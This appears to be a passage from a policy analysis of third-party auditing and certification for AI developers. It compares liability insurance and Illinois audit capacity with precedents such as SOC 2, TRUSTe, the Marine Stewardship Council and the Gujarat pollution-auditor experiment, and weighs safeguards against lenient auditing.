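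Weil would make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay for the mistake in claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside firm to assess the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which AI models are safe.

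Underwriters Laboratories, the model that AIUC's founders often cite, supports this argument better than it supports IVOs. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil points out that their customers are usually the people a faulty appliance would hurt, so they want strict tests. A rogue AI might instead attack a company that had never used it. Weil prefers the example of American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates cars on safety, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

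AI changes faster than most insured products, but policies could run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would reconsider the price after a new training run or a decision to release a model's weights. Insurers have also covered new risks, such as satellite launches, before they had a history of losses to base prices on, and they can charge more where they are unsure.

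The insurance market is not ready for this role, however. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes insurers excluding generative AI from existing policies, partly because a single flaw could cause losses at many companies at once. The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked a good way to verify their clients' security. CSIS therefore wants licensed IVOs to supply the missing information. On this view, insurers need information from verifiers before they can replace them, though insurers could avoid the conflict of interest by hiring the verifiers themselves.

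#### Losses that no insurer can pay

Very large losses are a more basic problem. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims. Each year a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion.

| Event | Expected loss to society | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion accident | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |
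| Total | $110 million | $11 million |

A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, because bankruptcy would limit the insurer's losses. The insurer would therefore demand good protection against ordinary accidents and largely ignore the worst ones.

Weil accepts this limit, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In AI Frontiers, Weil calls for continued public oversight of extreme risks, and for insurers to be required to disclose their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones. Weil also expects some overlap, because better containment and protection against theft reduce both small and large losses. That is plausible for many safeguards, but a precaution that helps only in a catastrophe would still get too little money.

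Other proposals would spread the largest losses. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give each a reason to watch the others. American nuclear operators already share costs this way after a reactor accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests compulsory catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but their money would go towards the losses if a defined catastrophe occurred. Both schemes would increase the sum available for compensation, though probably not to trillions of dollars.

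### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

The Illinois mandate may need fewer people than its critics fear. If the mandate covers ten developers and each audit occupies four specialists for six months, the work would fill 20 full-time jobs for a year, in a field of perhaps a few hundred specialists. At AVERI's planned budget of about $460,000 per person per year, the ten audits would cost about $9 million.

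But many of those specialists have other work, and some have ties to the developers. Connecticut's IVOs, any federal scheme, and developers that admit evaluators to their offices would compete for the same people. Judging whether safeguards are adequate also takes more expertise than checking whether a company followed its own policy. By 2028 there will probably be enough qualified people to do the Illinois audits in modest depth, but not to do thorough audits under several laws at once.

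A shortage of good auditors might be hard to see. The Illinois General Assembly made no exception for a developer that cannot find a good auditor, so the developer will hire whoever is available. A large accounting firm with a few outside experts on contract could probably meet the competence requirement, and one overworked expert might advise on several audits. Each developer could publish a report stating that it had "substantially complied", and readers might assume that all the reports were equally thorough. Cheap, nearly identical reports became a problem with SOC 2, even though a long-established profession performed those audits.

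Illinois makes the audit reports public, which gives it one advantage over SOC 2. Journalists and researchers can compare the reports, look for repeated wording and see which documents each auditor examined. Heavy redaction would weaken this check.

The mandate should also help train more auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a non-profit that evaluates AI, told Fathom in an interview for *The Missing Layer* that companies have no standard way to vet an evaluator and that evaluators have no legal protection. The paper adds that demand comes in bursts, which makes it hard to build a lasting business. Annual audits would provide steadier work, although ten clients can support only a small profession. The state could also publish a list of qualified auditors before 2028, or start with less demanding audits and say openly that they are shallow.

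The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions whether a private market is worth building for roughly five frontier developers. In comments on a proposal for assessing frontier models, it suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warned that a requirement to assess every new frontier model would be limited by the capacity of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies, which can usually pay more.

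## Whether founding partners weaken the criteria

The usual worry is that founding partners will write easy rules for themselves. The table shows how often that happened in eight schemes, and how often problems came later, from auditors competing for clients.

| Scheme | Anchor adopter | Side of the market | Means of pressure | Who wrote the criteria | Who pays the auditor | Criteria afterwards |
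|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade | Starbucks | Seller using the label | Sales and licence fees | Labelling organisations | Farmers' cooperatives, since 2004 | Minimum prices rose; TransFair admitted plantations |
| LEED | GSA and city governments | Buyers of buildings | Rules for their own buildings | USGBC's members, including GSA | Developer | Stricter on carbon, looser on wood |
| PCI DSS | Card networks | Neither; they ran the payment system | Fines, fees and exclusion | The networks | Merchant | 64 new requirements in version 4 |
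| SOC 2 | Large corporate customers | Buyers | Refusal to sign contracts | Accountants | Vendor | No known loosening |
| AIUC-1 | ElevenLabs, Intercom and others | Vendors | Reputation and expertise | AIUC, advised by vendors and buyers | Vendor | More requirements |
| CHAI | Hospitals and technology companies | Both | Money, staff and names | Members' working groups | Never settled | Laboratories never opened |
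| Appia | 13 initial members | Both, plus assessors and an insurer | Membership and expertise | Members | Undecided | Too early to tell |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic | Audited developer | Control of access | Anthropic, in its own policies | METR takes no fee from developers | Too early to tell |

The card networks are the only founding partners that clearly seem to have shaped the criteria in their own interest, by leaving out their own part of the payment system. California's energy commission used its position at USGBC to make LEED stricter. AIUC has certified two of its founding partners, and its list of requirements has grown, but the certificate is too new for anyone to tell whether those two companies got it more easily than others.

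The two clearest cases of relaxed criteria came late. Fair Trade USA admitted plantations eleven years after the Starbucks agreement, and LEED accepted the timber industry's label in 2026. Large companies stood to gain both times, but they had not founded the schemes.

Complaints about SOC 2 are about accountants who sign template reports for clients that want them quickly and cheaply; the written criteria did not get easier. Heartland, similarly, passed several PCI DSS assessments with the same flaw in its web form each time. Removing every founding partner from a scheme's board would not have prevented either problem.

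This comparison cannot show that founding partners are harmless, because the four older schemes all survived, and a scheme whose founders made it worthless might have disappeared before anyone studied it. Founders can also leave the criteria vague, which gives auditors more room to be lenient. A case in which nobody could change the criteria is therefore useful.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

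In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law sets the pollution limits. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor makes three one-day visits, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

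- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, while plants in the other group paid about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

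Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to it. So a few dishonest firms don't fully account for the false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged 24,000 were probably skipping some of the measurements. Delve's quoted price for SOC 2 also looked too low to cover a proper audit.

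The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecking. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. There is some weaker evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself in the second year.

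AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution audits. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but two honest auditors could examine the same AI developer and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. Rechecks would work best for narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran a test it had promised to run.

### TRUSTe and its respectable first members

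TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. According to *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), trustworthy companies founded it because they preferred private certification to the threatened federal regulation. At first, a site needed only a privacy policy, whatever it said. The criteria were therefore weak from the beginning, and they suited the founders' aim of avoiding regulation.

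Edelman checked the TRUSTe seal against data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a test computer to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

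A certificate that is easy to get can have this effect because a dubious site gains more from looking respectable than a famous one does. Edelman also looked at old membership lists.

| Date | Certified sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4%, probably because it includes less popular members. The zero in 1998 is weak evidence by itself, since 28 sites would have about a 38% chance of including no bad ones even at the 2006 rate. The change from 2000 to 2006 is more informative, because the share of bad sites almost doubled while membership hardly grew. Less careful companies must have been replacing more careful ones. However, Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour, and some may have changed since.

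Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of a good first group. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal prominently. Respected early members can therefore do harm without influencing any decision, because their good conduct hides how little the certificate does to keep others out. AIUC-1 and other new schemes run the same risk when they advertise their best-known customers.

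TRUSTe (2006) replied that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. The seal could still be uninformative if the rejected applicants were no worse than the rest or if the changes were minor. TRUSTe also had a fair objection to Edelman's measure, since TRUSTe's rules did not forbid spyware or large amounts of email. But most users probably did not know this, and they would have taken the seal as a sign of a safe site.

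TRUSTe also failed to carry out checks it had promised. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, and objected that it had let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive expressed regret at not living up to "our own standards" (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

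BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, had a smaller share of untrustworthy sites but was less widely adopted. It examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, about 1%, though the group is too small to rule out chance. The programme had issued only 631 privacy certificates in total. A backlog of applications built up, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

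### The Marine Stewardship Council

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs a label for sustainable fish. WWF, the environmental group, and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood processors, founded it in 1997. A group that included environmental organisations, academics, seafood companies and retailers spent two years writing the criteria, and finished before the council certified its first fishery in March 2000. The council had already become independent of both founders in 1999, according to the MSC (2018).

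This did not protect the Marine Stewardship Council from criticism. Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 formal objections, only one of which stopped a certification. The fisheries certified despite objections made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of the certified catch, so they were larger on average than the others.

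Christian and colleagues think the criteria leave too much to the certifiers' judgement. To pass, a fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and average at least 80 on each of three principles, which cover the fish stock, the ecosystem and management. Fisheries choose and pay the certifiers who award these scores. A fishery that passes also needs yearly audits and later reassessments, which mean more work for the certifier.

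The Pacific hake fishery shows how lenient scoring and weak criteria can reinforce each other. The stock was below its target level when the certifier began its assessment in 2007. A 2009 scientific report showed that the stock was at greater risk than expected, but the certifier did not consider it because it had come out during the assessment. The adjudicator accepted this and added that the fishery could have passed even with the report.

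The low success rate of objections is weaker evidence than it seems. To win, an objector had to show that no reasonable certifier could have given that score, and many generous scores would survive that test. The council replied that objections had led to 13 extra conditions for nine fisheries, and that certifiers had refused nine other applicants without anyone filing an objection (AFP, 2013). It also pointed out that some of the researchers or their employers had filed about a third of the objections.

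The two sides still report very different numbers. Raincoast's *Dismissal of objection to Alaska salmon fishery ‘seriously undermines’ credibility* puts the share of dismissed objections at about 95%, while the MSC says that four out of five objections changed the assessment. By the MSC's count, objections arose in 46 completed assessments and kept two fisheries from being certified. The other 44, or about 96%, did not end in refusal, which may be what Raincoast means by "dismissed". An objection can improve a fishery's conditions without preventing its certification.

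#### Large buyers also wanted more certificates

Large buyers seem fairly safe as founding partners because they suffer when weak rules let bad suppliers through, but the MSC's history suggests an exception for buyers with sourcing targets, which need enough certified fish to exist. Unilever wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005, and in 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011. Christian and colleagues write that Walmart's pledge put pressure on the MSC to certify large fisheries faster.

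The council also earns licence fees based on the volume of fish sold under its label, and these fees grew from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49% in 2011. Neither fact proves that Walmart got the criteria changed. But Walmart, an anchor adopter that had not helped found the scheme, seems to have created more pressure than Unilever did after 1999.

WWF no longer controls the council it helped to found. In March 2026, WWF objected to the renewed certification of an Antarctic krill fishery. WWF-Australia's *Mismanagement of Antarctic Krill Fishery Putting Whales at Risk* (2026) argues that the fishery depletes krill in particular areas where other animals depend on it. ASOC's *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery* (2026) announced a separate objection from a coalition of conservation groups, which had also opposed the fishery's first certification in 2009.

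Both objections failed in November. The company stresses that catch limits allow boats to take only about 1% of the krill in the region (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine’s Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC*). That figure does not address WWF's point, because boats could take that 1% from the few places where penguins and whales feed. The fishery's voluntary closures around penguin colonies in the breeding season are a better answer, at least for penguins.

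The label has kept growing despite these disputes. Ohlemeier (2026), in *Record Number of Fisheries Engaged in MSC Global Program*, reports 789 participating fisheries, 7% more than a year earlier.

### Can procurement spread an AI certificate?

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that an AI certificate could spread as SOC 2 did. Large customers would require it from vendors, which would make it compulsory in practice without a law. They cite no evidence for their account of SOC 2, though it broadly matches McKenzie's.

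An AI certificate would start without the existing demand and the licensed profession that helped SOC 2. If certified companies asked their suppliers for it, many of those requests would soon reach the few developers whose models other companies build on. These developers could refuse and keep most of their customers, whereas a small software supplier that refuses a SOC 2 request may lose the sale.

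Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a certificate to require more than SOC 2 does. Companies would have to show that their AI benefits people in actual use, with stronger evidence for each higher tier. The evidence for a hospital's system would differ from that for a bank's, so one certificate would be hard to apply everywhere. The lowest tier is meant to make adoption easier by relying on records that many responsible companies already keep, but it could also reward companies for what they were doing anyway.

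They raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that buyers may care more about price, speed and brand. They propose building the certificate into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance prices. That would work if large institutions adopted the certificate before it became valuable, but getting them to do so is the original circular problem. By their assessment, only one of ten existing AI governance instruments, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gives the market a strong signal.

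Investors may not be able to judge whether the criteria have been weakened. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% expected companies with better responsible AI practices to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might well ask for a certificate, but they would struggle to tell a strict one from a weak one.

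Procurement can spread a certificate without making anyone care about its quality. Suppose 100 customers ask a vendor for a report, and each customer's business is worth $1,000 to the vendor. A strict audit costs $40,000 and a lenient one $15,000. If ten customers read the report and would reject a lenient audit, the vendor saves $25,000 by choosing the lenient one and loses only $10,000 in business. It will prefer the strict audit only if more than 25 customers would read the report and reject a lenient audit. In DeepDelver's account of Delve, many of the large customers only recorded that a report existed.

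The argument is plausible as a prediction about adoption if some large buyers name a particular certificate in their contracts. Simcoe and Toffel's study, in which LEED spread from public to private buildings, also supports that prediction. The argument gives much less reason to expect good audits.

### Safeguards and what they cost in adoption

Assigned auditors have the strongest evidence, from the Gujarat experiment, but would be the hardest to introduce in a voluntary scheme. Factories in Gujarat could not avoid the audit because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity, but an AI vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could choose another certificate or none. The fee in the experiment was also almost twice what other plants paid.

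Illinois would be a better place to start, because its audits will be compulsory. If ten developers needed audits, rechecking 20% would mean auditing two of them a second time each year. AIUC could also assign auditors from its approved list, though this would not change AIUC's own testing.

#### Limits on income from one client

Nobody seems to have tested these limits directly, but Gujarat's older rules give some reason to doubt that they work. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. A team with 15 clients paying equal fees would get less than 7% of its income from each, below the usual warning level of 10% or 15%. False reports were still common. An auditor that doesn't fear losing any one client may still want a reputation for leniency among the others.

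A limit would be little burden on a scheme like AIUC-1 once its auditors had many clients, but it could leave frontier developers with no eligible auditor. For SOC 2, it would make more sense to apply the limit to all the clients that one software company refers.

#### Criteria before adopters, and founders who leave

Fair Trade and the MSC both had criteria before their large customers joined. Fair Trade kept its minimum prices after Starbucks joined, which is modest evidence that setting criteria first helps protect them. The MSC case shows the limits of this safeguard, since certifiers can interpret finished criteria generously. TRUSTe also had its first criteria in place early, but they required almost nothing.

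Waiting takes time and money. The MSC took almost three years from its launch to issue its first certificate, whereas AIUC took about seven months. AI also changes too fast for criteria to stay fixed, so a new body could instead fix the rules for changing them, including a duty to publish drafts, comments and votes. That would cost less than waiting, but founding partners might share less of what they know if competitors could read their comments.

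Founder seats that expire address a different danger, which is that the first members keep control after the scheme no longer needs them. The card networks still own the PCI council two decades after they created it. At the MSC, WWF's failed objection is good evidence that a founder can lose control, but it does not show that the criteria improved as a result. Expiring seats also would not have limited Walmart's influence, because Walmart never had a founder's role.

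Companies will pay less for a seat that expires. This could be a problem for Appia, which presents early influence over the criteria as a reason to join. It could offer founding members lower fees instead. The seats should probably expire on a date set at the start, because members who have to vote themselves out may keep putting it off.

#### Published refusals

Edelman could question TRUSTe's rigour years before the FTC acted, partly because TRUSTe published some of its record. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Since 2003, it had received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The MSC's public objections likewise let critics and defenders argue about the same cases.

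Refusal rates are easy to misread. A strict body may refuse few applicants because weak ones don't apply or withdraw before the decision, and a rate can sound respectable, as TRUSTe's 12% did, without showing that the body is strict. Publishing how many applicants failed each requirement, what they changed, and how many withdrew would be more useful. Naming the companies that failed would deter others from applying, especially while the scheme is small. Anonymous totals would deter far fewer, although readers could often guess the names if a scheme had only five or six clients.

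#### An outside standards board

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to set and update standards for AI audits. They think standards written by industry lack credibility and fixed ones go out of date too quickly. They say a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. Their board would have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product. Developers, auditors, governments and the public would all have a continuing part in the board's work.

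The proposal overlaps with the body that Brundage and colleagues want to oversee auditors, but it focuses on keeping the standards current. It relies mainly on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting. These are reasonable models, but none shows how outcomes differ with and without a board, and Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that drug regulation has suffered from capture.

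The MSC has some experience with an outside body, although that body oversees certifiers and does not write standards. Under a revised objections process that began as a pilot in February 2025, the body investigates most objections itself. In the krill case, its final report came about eight months after the objections. An AI company would find a similar delay hard to accept, because it might have replaced the model by then. But a shared board could also make adoption easier for vendors. If several certificates followed the same audit standards, a vendor would be less afraid of paying for one that customers later ignored.

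A board would not by itself stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that the American accounting reforms of 2002 left out compulsory auditor rotation, which three former heads of the securities regulator had supported. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. A board for AI audits would have a better chance if it could also assign auditors or order a second audit, but developers are more likely to resist those powers than new standards.
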